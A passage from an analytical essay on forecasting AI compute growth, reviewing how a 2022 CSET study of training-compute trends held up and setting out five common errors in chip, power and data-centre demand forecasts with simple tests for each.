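*AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reached a conclusion that holds up much better. It tested a trend that OpenAI had reported in 2018, in which the computing used for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser compared the trend with the money, chips and energy available to developers. They judged that it could last a few more years at most and might already have slowed.

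They were right about that trend. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 using about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, a training run in July 2025 would have used nearly 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. All the AI chips sold by the end of that year would have needed more than a century to complete it. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50,000 times less.

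The slowdown had indeed begun. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, was trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero nearly three years earlier.

But growth then picked up again. The computing used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or more than fourfold a year. This is compatible with Lohn and Musser's argument that AI could not rely exclusively on more computing for the next decade, but a reader who took them to mean that growth in computing was nearly over would have been wrong.

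The check would have been more useful if it had included a maximum growth rate. At the end of 2025, a six-month run on a fifth of the world's AI chips could have reached 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would be growth of nearly eightfold a year from GPT-3's training compute, so hardware ruled out 11.5-fold growth but not the fourfold growth that followed. Nobody could have calculated this limit precisely in January 2022, because most of the chips did not exist yet, but a range of possible growth rates for chip production would have shown which trends were safe to reject.

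### Five errors and how to catch them

These cases contain five kinds of error. Most of the tests for them need only figures that the analyst already has.

| Error | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply | Treating today's chips, or today's usable text, as all there will be | Find the growth in supply at which the result changes |
| Wrong reference class | Using growth of the whole semiconductor industry for AI chips | Use the chosen rate to predict the latest year with known figures |
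| Mismatched units | Counting small GPUs as H100s | Multiply the count by a typical price or power and compare it with a known total |
| Ignored reallocation | Assuming that AI's share of wafers or memory stays constant | Calculate what share of the larger pool the forecast needs |
| Demand counted twice | Adding up requests for the same data centre | Match requests by customer, size and date |

Assuming that supply will stay fixed is the easiest error to see in hindsight. In the third quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold AI chips equivalent to 74,000 H100s. Someone who assumed that the world would have only a year's worth of chips at that sales rate, and that one developer could use a fifth of them for six months, would have limited a training run to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 exceeded that limit within three years. Villalobos and colleagues made a related error in 2022 when they projected that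 high-quality text would run out in 2024.

London Economics International assumed that chip supply would grow, so here the test for fixed supply is how much faster it would need to grow. Using the firm's own figure for power per chip, meeting the American forecasts would take half of world chip production if output grew 27% a year from 2024, and 72% if it grew 16% a year. Both rates are well below the 44% growth of 2023. If the firm had published these figures beside its 10% growth rate, readers could have seen that its verdict depended on an unusually sharp slowdown.

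Testing the growth rate against a known year would have exposed the wrong reference class even sooner. Nvidia's computing revenue would have risen to about $46 billion at the firm's 19% growth rate for 2024, less than half the actual figure. Prices and the mix of chips also affect revenue, but they can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Price is a useful check for mismatched units because companies publish revenue more often than chip counts. If all 3.76 million of Nvidia's GPUs in 2023 had been H100s at about $30,000 each, they would have brought in $113 billion, about three times the reported $36.2 billion. The same method works for power. Multiplying the number of machines in 1999 by 1,000 watts gives totals too high to be consistent with measured electricity use in homes and offices.

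Testing whether production could shift to AI starts with the factories that supply both AI and other industries. At Patel's figure of 61,000 leading-edge wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips, the 57 GW in the American forecasts would require about 3.5 million wafers. That is 15% of the roughly 23 million that factories would make in six years if output stayed at the 2025 level. Customers in other countries would add to this demand, but most wafers still go to other products. Memory can also shift quickly. Epoch AI notes that high-bandwidth memory rose from about 30% to 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in one quarter of 2024.

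Double counting is the hardest error to test from outside, because utilities rarely publish the names of applicants. An analyst can compare the number of requests before and after a utility demands deposits, as at AEP Ohio, or ask how many applicants have signed contracts that make them pay for unused power. London Economics International examined contracts with minimum payments ranging from 50% to 85% of the agreed capacity. A developer is unlikely to accept such terms in three places for one data centre, so signed contracts are a much better guide to future demand than the length of the queue.
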